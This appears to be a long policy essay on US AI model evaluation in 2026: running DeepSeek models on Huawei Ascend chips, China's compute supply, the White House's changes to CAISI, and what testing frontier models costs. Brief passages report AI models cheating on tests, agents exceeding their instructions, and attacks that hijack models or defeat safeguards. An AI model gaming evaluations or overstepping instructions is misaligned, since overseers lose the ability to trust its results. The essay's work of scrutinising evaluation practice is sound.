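Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen who had no chip to sell, had much more difficulty. In July 2026 Yu described two projects on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One used V4 Flash to grade the answers of 20 other models, and the other used a version of V4 Flash that could also read images.

Getting them to work took twelve changes to Huawei's inference software. Yu also had to turn off several features meant to speed up the system because they gave wrong results or caused crashes. Under heavy load the chips sometimes failed with error codes that were almost impossible to trace, so a separate program checked the system every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. In the grading project, total speed peaked at about four streams of requests. With six streams, each ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

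Once the image model worked, it matched or beat its reference scores, so the problem was the engineering effort, not the quality of the answers. Yu warns that the speed figures are rough, that the two models were unusually demanding, and that later software has probably fixed some of the faults. Zuo and colleagues had served 96 requests on every chip, but with a different model and a far larger system. The gap therefore doesn't measure Huawei's advantage in expertise alone, though that advantage probably explains a large part of it.

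NIST's engineers know Nvidia's software much better than Huawei's, so a slow result on Ascend could reflect their inexperience. Using DeepSeek's published code would bring them closer to what a skilled Chinese company achieves, but then they would need to tune Nvidia's machine just as expertly. It would be fairest to report two results for each machine, one with standard software and one with the best available.

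In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, written for SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) instead measured the parts of an Ascend 950PR directly, for example by timing how long its cores wait for data from memory. Such measurements help explain why a chip is fast or slow, but they don't show how many tasks a model would solve on it. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. Their view is hard to reconcile with Yu's experience, though DeepSeek had released a large set of Ascend tools in September, after Yu's report.

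They also found that Huawei sells many variants of the 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the parts it makes meet the full specification. A tester with one machine should therefore name the exact variant and not treat it as typical.

China's state research academy CAICT has a program much like the test described above. On 27 April 2026, three days after V4's release, it announced inference and fine-tuning tests of the whole V4 family on Chinese chips, servers and clusters, Huanqiu reported. CAICT looks at speed, cost, completeness and how easily engineers can adapt the model, and it added tasks with long texts, code and agents. Ease of adaptation is worth measuring, as Yu's twelve patches suggest. The announcement gave no results and did not mention an Nvidia machine for comparison.

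CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which wants Chinese chips to succeed. CAICT's endorsements may also contain little information. In 2025 one of its laboratories verified that a card from the Chinese chip designer Sophgo could run R1 stably and effectively, according to a company statement reported by Dataconomy (2025). A customer would learn that the card worked, which is not enough to decide whether to buy it.

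A Beijing computing company, 北电数智, tested ten leading Chinese AI chips on inference in November 2026. It concluded that the newest generation had clearly improved, according to 中金在线's *北电数智完成国产AI芯片测试，加速大模型推理落地* (2026). The comparison is useful to Chinese buyers, but US officials want to know how the chips compare with Nvidia's.

### Adding a small training run

Running a finished model says little about whether a chip can train a new one. Training also needs the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, and a single fault can stop thousands of them. A tester with one machine could still train a small model for a few days and measure how much of the chips' peak speed it uses:

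share of peak used = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak speed of each)

By the usual estimate, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. Suppose 16 Ascend 910Cs, each with a peak of 780 trillion operations a second, train a model with a billion active parameters on 624,000 tokens a second. The chips do 3.7 quadrillion useful operations a second out of a possible 12.5 quadrillion, or 30%.

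The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the work in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. This hardly matters for most very large models but can matter a lot for small ones. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counted every operation in the same way on both kinds of chip, and found that the core of attention made up 26.5% of the arithmetic in a small model on Ascend and 18.8% in a larger one on Nvidia's H100. Testers should also count every operation.

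Huawei's Pangu Team trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak computing speed, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The team considered the model comparable to R1. The team had started at 18.9% of peak on about 4,000 chips, so better software and settings raised each chip's output by roughly 60%.

For comparison, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on Nvidia's B300 ran at 21% of the chip's peak speed. The B300 would still be about twice as fast as the Ascend 910C, because its peak is about 2,250 trillion operations a second. At 21% it does about 470 trillion, while a 910C at 30% would do 234 trillion. The Beam figure also fell to 18% when the average included the slow periods after restarts, and a test that lasts a few days on 16 chips would include few of those.

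Ascend's weakness in 2025 seems to have been reliability over long training runs. That August, the Financial Times cited unnamed people who said DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. Toolnavs, a website about AI tools, also describes a return to Nvidia for training while Chinese chips handled more of the inference. Neither account establishes whether the main problem was the chips, the links between them or the software.

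By the following summer, Chinese groups were reporting successes. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cited the Shenzhen government as saying that a team led by Huawei had adjusted all 1.6 trillion of V4's parameters on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. This was post-training, which refines an existing model and usually takes much less computing than building one. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. Less than two weeks later, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, listed five models trained on Chinese chips and noted that more laboratories were trying the chips for the earlier phases of training.

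On 4 December China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model that it said it had trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. A cluster of that size could do the arithmetic for the first phase of V4's training in about 59 days if it ran at 30% of its peak speed, or about 93 days at 18.9%. So a chip shortage doesn't necessarily stop China from training a model like V4 on Ascend. It has a bigger effect on how many experiments developers can run beforehand and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

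### From one chip to a whole country

Testing the speed of one Ascend chip can't show how many Huawei can make. The Institute for Progress, where Tim Fist works, estimated Huawei's output in B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300s that would provide the same computing power. In June, Feith (2026) gave the figures to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream*, with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei in 2026 and about 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output would be roughly 1 to 2% of the American figure.

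Feith, a former Trump administration official, was arguing for tighter export controls, so the estimate is worth checking against other numbers. The production plans that Bloomberg reported would give Huawei at most 800,000 two-die chips in 2026. If these were all 910Cs, their 16-bit speed would equal that of about 277,000 B300s, or 4% of the American total. If they were all 950DTs, which Chinese state media said have 13% of the computing power of Nvidia's chip, they would equal about 104,000, or 1.5%. The percentage stays small, though it depends heavily on which chips Huawei makes and which operations the analyst counts.

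The comparison leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors. "American" here mostly means designed in America. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and many go to customers in other countries.

Chinese companies also depend on foreign chips. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. By 16-bit speed, the median equals about 290,000 B300s, more than the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make in 2026. Smuggling is hard to measure, as the wide range suggests, but even the low estimate is large compared with Huawei's output.

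Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP cited reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company. The combined 16-bit speed of those chips is more than half that of Huawei's annual production, using the low estimate. Washington has since extended its controls to some overseas data centers, so this supply may shrink.

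A Chinese chip may depend on foreign parts and equipment. The same committee found that China had virtually no domestic supply of the fast memory AI chips need and spent $38 billion with major foreign makers of chip equipment in 2024. The committee had a reason to stress this dependence, because it wanted Congress to restrict those sales, and Huawei had already announced its own memory for the 950 series. Still, chips made with Dutch and Japanese machines are weak evidence of what China could make if it could no longer buy those machines or get them serviced.

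A chip test also doesn't show where the model's abilities came from. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee reported that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depended on answers that developers had collected from American models, partly through fake accounts. If a Chinese company trained a model this way and ran it on Ascend chips, the test would show that China can run the model on its own hardware, but not that China could have developed it without access to American AI.

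Software improves so quickly that a test from July could be badly out of date by December, even on the same machine. MiniMax's founder said M4 had become 55 times as efficient in two months, partly because the model now uses only about 0.2% of the data in some of its calculations (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). That is a company's claim about its own product, and the founder still gave M4 only 50 points out of 100, blaming a lack of computing power. But even a tenth of that gain would matter more than most differences between chips. AI may also speed up software tuning. *AscendGYM* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, tests how well AI agents can speed up 48 pieces of low-level Ascend code taken from real training and inference work.

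A chip test is still worth running because it measures the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed engineers can use in practice. Estimating a country's computing power requires both figures, but also the number of chips, which has to come from other evidence such as factory output, customs records and intelligence.

### Getting the chips

BIS's 2025 guidance lets people examine an individual Ascend chip to learn what it can do, but one chip can't hold V4's 800 gigabytes of parameters. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel tested holds about 137 gigabytes, so a tester would need at least six chips, and in practice more. The guidance names only 910-series chips, but BIS's reasoning about American software and equipment could also apply to the 950.

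The legal problem looks solvable for NIST because BIS is also part of the Commerce Department. BIS could give NIST and its contractors written permission to buy a stated number of Ascend machines and use them for testing. A university or private laboratory could ask for the same permission.

Finding a seller may be harder. China barred its companies from dealing with TechInsights after the firm took Huawei's chips apart, and a Chinese supplier would probably hesitate to sell to an American agency. A middleman in another country might help, but the tester would then have to check which variant of the chip it had received and whether earlier use had worn it out.

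Renting time from a Chinese cloud company would be quicker, but it would also need BIS's permission because the guidance covers use as well as purchase. The tester couldn't measure the electricity or inspect the chips, and a provider that recognized the customer could assign its best machine. But the tester wouldn't have to send any secret tasks to China, because public ones are good enough for this comparison.

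### Would publishing the results help Huawei?

A detailed report on which operations run slowly or give wrong answers would give Huawei free quality control. It might also help Beijing see which American restrictions hurt most and where to spend its money.

But Huawei can test its own chips, and it knows far more about them than NIST does. Yu has already published the error codes and described the patches, and DeepSeek has released its production software for free. NIST could add a trustworthy comparison with Nvidia's current chips, which would be most useful to people who have neither machine, such as members of Congress and foreign buyers. It could publish the speed, energy and cost ratios with its methods, and keep the list of bugs inside the government.

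The stronger objection is that Huawei could quote a good result to customers in countries where it competes with Nvidia, just as Yitu quoted NIST's face recognition results. The Commerce Department might then be tempted to publish only the tests in which Ascend did badly. If it did, buyers would soon notice and have good reason to stop believing those results.

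## May to December 2026: the public reports stop and the White House steps in

During 2026 the Commerce Department lost some of its control over what its AI testers did and published. Official documents, including an executive order in June, record part of this change. The only sources for other parts, including a reported instruction to stop publishing, are officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

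### Four days in April, one announcement in May

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed Burns four days later, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

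On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported, citing a spokesperson, that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form. CAISI therefore had voluntary access to models from five leading American developers.

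By the following Monday, the announcement's web address led to an error message, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which cites Reuters. The reason for the removal is less certain. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August article for CNN, cites unnamed sources who said the White House wanted the page removed because it would conflict with a planned executive order. The agreements themselves seem to have survived.

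Officials were fighting over that order. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a proposal from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director for a large AI testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. A third group opposed almost any regulation. On 21 May Trump called off the signing at the last minute, worried that the order would weaken America's lead.

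The Next Web says the May draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. That is hard to reconcile with *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, which found only two notable differences between the May draft and the final order. The final order cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. If BGR is right, Commerce gained a little from the delay.

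### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the job of designing a new testing process to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult NIST, among others. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

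The process has several steps:

- The agencies create a classified benchmarking process for hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold.
- The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model.
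- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using the arrangement to create a licensing system. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not necessarily right before the public release, a distinction some news reports missed.

The order doesn't name a benchmark or require a comparison with China. It calls only for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", so it wouldn't cover biology, software engineering, cost or censorship. The NSA could run a Chinese open-weight model through the same tests, and would probably want to. But a threshold is designed to sort models into two groups, whereas CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 compared models in five domains.

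The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provided no new money and left important details open, including the definition of a covered model. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration had cut the staff of CISA, one of the lead agencies, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

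### The reported instruction to stop

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. As background, it describes a fear that people would misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. A White House spokeswoman responded only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

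The order does not forbid CAISI from publishing, so if the reports are right, the instruction to stop publishing was a separate decision. Gold's sources described a broader instruction, under which CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings. That would have been strange, because CAISI chaired the government's interagency group on AI testing.

But NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, and a joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July. The public accounts don't show whether officials exempted Chinese models, approved these two reports individually or relaxed the instruction.

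After that, NIST listed no new model evaluations in its AI news up to 5 December. This gap of about four and a half months is little evidence of a halt by itself, since it is no longer than the one between the Kimi K2 Thinking report in December 2025 and the V4 report in May, when nobody had reported a halt. It is more suspicious because Chinese companies released several important models during the autumn and CAISI had published two reports in one week in July.

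### More than 40 completed, about five published

News reports often exaggerate how much CAISI used to publish. In a May announcement that was later deleted, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) repeats the number but describes the evaluations as published and says they served as a public baseline.

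The published ones make a much shorter list:

| Published | Models evaluated | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Britain | United States |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI's o1, with Britain | United States |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
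| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with Britain | China |

About five reports were public when NIST gave its figure of 40 evaluations, or roughly one report for every eight evaluations. The ratio is approximate because NIST didn't explain what it counted as one evaluation, and the first DeepSeek report covered three models.

The list also shows that the unit hadn't published a separate evaluation of an American model since 2024. Later reports included American models only for comparison. A halt that applied only to American models would therefore have withheld very little from the public, and less than a halt on Chinese models.

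### A framework nobody outside can read

Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. On 3 August, two days after the deadline in the June order, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. Gold reported later that month that people inside the AI companies were still unsure which models the framework covered.

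Officials still disagreed about who should do the testing. Some wanted to send it through the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Much of the industry preferred CAISI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work after the May agreements. The companies' preference matters because the testing depends on their consent, though they have an obvious reason to prefer a tester that can't regulate them.

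### CAISSI and the White House

The 29 September order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary also led to CAISI being renamed CAISSI. In late November, NIST's page for the center still listed comparing American and foreign systems among its duties. The page also lists CAISSI as the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities. On paper, then, the NSA handles classified tests and CAISSI handles unclassified ones, though the May agreements had allowed CAISI to work in classified settings too.

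On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar". Clayton now coordinated AI policy for the whole government, although the intelligence agencies hadn't got the testing center that the cyber director's office had proposed in the spring.

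A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The Information cited a White House official, who attributed the change to problems in coordinating with Commerce. A senior Commerce official gave The Information a different account, saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run the center.

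If that is true, the White House's role in managing the center began around April, the month it removed Burns, rather than in October. The source had a reason to present the change as Lutnick's idea, so the claim needs some caution.

In November the Associated Press also cited two former officials who said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. CAISSI was still officially part of NIST, and NIST's director was still the center's acting head.

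CAISSI published no more test results in 2026 after the summer, but it continued to issue guidance on testing AI. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. The guide ends by advising companies to share information about such incidents publicly. On 24 November the center asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), about measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task.

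### The case for secrecy

A test result can help an attacker. In their July assessment of Kimi K3, for example, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. They also counted how often it reached each stage of turning a software flaw into a working attack. In 41 tasks, K3 never reached the most serious stage, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. A criminal could learn from this which free model to download and where it would need human help.

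Secrecy also makes a threshold harder to game. A developer who knew the tasks and the passing score could train a model to finish just below it, much as Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just under an export limit. This matters less while the framework is voluntary, because a developer can avoid the designation by staying out.

Companies also lend the government unreleased models. They might stop if NIST published a model's weaknesses before the company could fix them, or if the results revealed too much to competitors.

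These are good reasons to keep some things secret, but they apply much more to American models before release than to Chinese models that anyone can download. Someone who wants to know whether K3 will help with hacking can test the model directly. Secrecy also carries a risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

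### The case for publishing

In late June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. He supported the administration's security goals and suggested that the NSA and CAISI work together. But he argued that public results help American companies that build models and benchmarks, and that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

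Chinese developers can also benefit from reading the results, though less than it might seem. Z.ai can see that GLM-5.2 did badly on PortBench, CAISI's program-translation test, but it can't see the tasks. An American company choosing a model has no such test, so the results give it a comparison it could hardly make itself.

Publication also lets outsiders find problems and ask about them. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. Six days later, the K3 assessment gave the same model 24%. A change in settings could explain the difference.

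Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, was more concerned about what CAISI had left out. In August Khanna wrote to Lutnick, citing reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The letter, from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), asked why the White House had removed CAISI's leaders and blocked its reports, and whether it would test future Chinese models for party talking points. (It describes Fall's departure in one place as a resignation and in another as an ouster.)

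The July reports have no findings on agreement with the party's claims, which the two evaluations of 2025 had measured. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capability, hijacking and safeguards, and the K3 assessment covers only hacking. CAISI may have withheld results, or it may not have run the tests. Trump's AI Action Plan told it to study censorship but to publish "as appropriate", which allows either. The security argument can't justify the omission, because knowing that a model repeats Beijing's account of Taiwan doesn't help anyone break into a network.

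### Would closeness to the White House help?

Commerce had given CAISI's findings little weight. Within weeks of the June order, the department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, the version it had released to the public. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision. An office whose staff work directly with the president's advisers is harder to ignore. Some people quoted by the Associated Press also thought the office might get more money.

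The UK's AI Security Institute is close to the British government and still publishes. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has more influence across government than CAISI has had in Washington. In July it released its own measurements of how far open-weight models trail in hacking.

Critics fear that White House officials would soften or alter findings to please the AI industry. No public evidence shows that they have changed a result, but they have had strong interests in particular companies, and such interests would give any adviser a reason to prefer some test results to others. The White House removed a director who had worked at Anthropic, and according to Transformer, two of the president's most senior officials later pressed Commerce to restore access to Anthropic's models.

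Publishing the reports is the best protection against interference, because outsiders can compare NIST's scores with those of Britain's institute or private testers. Moving the staff closer to the White House would be much less worrying if the reports kept coming. Stopping the reports at the same time removes the easiest way to discover interference.

### What NIST could publish safely

The GLM-5.2 report is a good example to follow because it gives 21 pages of scores, margins of error and methods without revealing the private tests. CAISI described 30 malicious hacking requests in general terms but didn't print them. Its biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so a would-be attacker can't tell from the published figures which model to trust.

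A reasonable division would look something like this:

| Part of an evaluation | Main risk of publishing it | What NIST could do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores and margins of error | Shows criminals which free model is strongest | Publish, since they can try the models themselves |
| Scaffold, token limits and chips | Very little | Publish |
| Cost, adoption and censorship | Very little | Publish |
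| Private test tasks | Developers could train on them | Publish a few samples, and the rest after retiring the test |
| Texts that hijack a model or defeat its safeguards | Anyone could copy them | Give them to the developer |
| New flaws in real software | Attackers could use them at once | Tell the software's maker, and publish after a fix |
| Answers about biological or chemical weapons | Could serve as instructions | Keep them secret |
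| Scores of unreleased American models | Exposes trade secrets and attracts thieves | Wait until release |

The hardest decision is whether to publish detailed hacking results, such as the stage-by-stage counts for K3. These results help defenders judge which attacks to expect, but also help attackers plan. Publishing them probably does more good than harm if the model is already free to download. For a closed model that only a few organizations can use, NIST could publish the overall score and withhold the stage results until those organizations have had time to fix their systems.

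## What a standards body would need to keep frontier benchmarks current

Permission to publish helps CAISI only if it has recent results, and the leading Chinese models change quickly. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking. A month later, NIST reported that Kimi K3 had beaten it, scoring 32% on ExploitBench. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in November that NIST had since ranked a newer Z.ai model first. This was probably GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August and appears in NIST's list of CAISI's publications. So CAISI published at least one more result after July, although it didn't appear in NIST's general AI news.

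### Thirty people and $10 million

The Associated Press story on ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. Gold reported less than $15 million and a staff of roughly 30. According to Transformer, the figures differ because the center receives half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology, on top of the $10 million Congress appropriated. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) says Congress gave NIST $10 million for 2026 with instructions to evaluate China's frontier models and estimate the gap with American ones. This is apparently the same $10 million, and the center also has to test American models and write guidance.

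Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. The ratios differ because Transformer includes the loan in the American total, but both imply a British budget of $80 to $90 million. The British institute has a little over three times the staff, so it has about twice as much money per employee to spend on things like computing and outside experts.

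If each of CAISI's 30 employees costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, staffing costs $7.5 million a year. That leaves $2.5 million for everything else, or $7.5 million while the loan lasts.

Hiring is difficult even when there is money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers. Senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also hold shares in companies whose models they would have to test. Each departure also hurts a small staff more. Transformer identified Paul Christiano as the center's head of AI safety in the summer, but by August Gold was calling him a former adviser.

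### Choosing and writing the tasks

A tester first has to decide which abilities matter. For hacking and weapons, that takes specialists and sometimes secret information about threats, which NIST has to get from other agencies. CAISI can do this through the interagency group on AI testing, if the White House lets it attend the meetings.

The choice also depends on what the results are for. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, argues that Commerce should focus more on what Chinese models can do and less on how far behind they are. A free model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model does it better. That is a good argument for testing hacking and biology against fixed danger levels. It is less persuasive for export controls, because officials use them to preserve the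 American lead and need to know how large it is.

The American frontier's recent pace, about 54 points a month on CAISI's scale, gives a rough idea of how often a tester must replace the tasks. Suppose the tasks in a benchmark are all equally hard and the best model solves half of them, which is odds of 1. A score of 95% means odds of 19. Getting there takes about 536 points (200 triple the odds), or ten months. The same calculation for other starting scores gives:

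| Best model's score at launch | Months until the best model scores 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 5 |

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so they can stay useful for longer, but a suite covering five domains probably still needs several new benchmarks a year. UK AISI sorts its short hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty, which should let it add harder tasks without starting again.

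Most of the cost of a new benchmark is expert time. If each question takes ten hours to write and review, at $100 an hour, a 600-question benchmark costs $600,000. Five such benchmarks a year would cost $3 million, more than CAISI would have left from its appropriation after paying its staff.

The center has therefore turned to a contractor. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 models. Accuracy was typically about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. The models usually answered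 even when they identified a dangerous use for the question. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale and the center announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before DualChem appeared, though work on the questions may have started much later. If the best models improve at chemistry as fast as they have on CAISI's suite, they will reach 95% accuracy on DualChem about eight months after its launch.

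Scale also has a conflict of interest. It sells testing to governments and companies, and in 2025 Meta, which makes AI models, bought 49% of it. People at Scale know the secret questions, and Meta would benefit from seeing them. Scale has also offered to build such tests "over and over again" in other fields, so it gains if the first one shows alarming gaps. There is no evidence that any of this affected DualChem, and the government, not Scale, chose chemistry. NIST could still protect itself by having someone else write a fifth of the questions and checking that models score about the same on both parts. It could also score the models itself and forbid Scale from selling chemistry training data while the benchmark is in use.

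### Guarding the tasks and getting the models

Companies don't always publish an open-weight model's weights at launch. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, but the British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment on July 23. Until the weights are out, a tester has to use the company's online service and risks revealing private tasks to the company. The House Homeland Security Committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which NIST could not prevent.

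For American models, CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with five developers. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their recent models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, so its larger staff and budget probably explain much of the difference. CAISI may also have reported some findings privately.

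Federal purchasing could give the center some leverage without a new law. CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to support evaluations when the government buys AI for its USAi service. If agencies bought only models that the center had tested, American developers, unlike Chinese ones, would have a good reason to cooperate, as face recognition companies did.

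Private tasks must run on machines that the developer can't observe. Rented cloud servers are fine for ordinary tests, but CNAS warns that a commercial provider could log sensitive queries. CNAS wants the Energy Department's national laboratories to run classified tests of Chinese models and write summaries that the government could declassify and add to public reports. To run its own classified tests, CAISI would probably have to borrow computers and rooms from another agency.

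Closed models are harder to test on private tasks, because the developer won't share the model and the tester doesn't want to share the tasks. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyze data without disclosing it. OpenMined's methods might eventually let a tester run a closed model on tasks that the developer can't read.

NIST also has its own platform for testing models on hidden data, the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also ran the face recognition tests, launched the evaluation in July. Under NIST's (2026) plan, developers can volunteer their models for tests in a closed environment on data they have never seen. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

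This is useful experience for CAISI, a separate part of NIST. But the platform doesn't yet test hacking or long agent tasks, and Chinese companies can decline to take part.

### Running the tests

Repeating a developer's published test confirms that the tester's set-up is right, but the GLM-5.2 assessment shows why testers also need private tests. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

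The computing is cheap. CAISI's two largest agent benchmarks for DeepSeek V4, on software repair and hacking, have 774 tasks between them. Suppose the model writes 150,000 tokens on each task, reads 400,000 new ones and rereads 9.6 million. It would write 116 million tokens in total, which would take about 16 hours on a server that writes 2,000 tokens a second. At DeepSeek's launch prices, the whole run would cost around $1,050, and trying every task five times would cost about $5,000.

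CAISI can afford to run one Chinese model through an existing suite. American models cost more, and long simulated attacks use far more tokens. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that an evaluation laboratory would need millions of dollars of computing a year, which is plausible for testing dozens of models and doing some original research.

A tester doesn't have enough staff time to read everything the model writes. Those 116 million tokens are about 87 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 5,800 hours, or nearly three working years, to check a single model's results for cheating. In practice a tester has to let another AI model flag suspicious runs, then have engineers read those and a random sample of the rest. CAISI has engineers who have studied this kind of cheating, but reading the runs takes time away from their other work.

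The center also needs statisticians. NIST's guide AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use to analyze results. Suppose an AI model always solves the same 24 of 30 mathematics problems and always fails the other six. Running the test 100 times gives 80% every time, so the score looks certain. But another 30 problems of the same kind could easily have produced 73% or 87%. A tester who wants to describe general mathematical ability should report this larger uncertainty, which repeating the same problems doesn't reduce.

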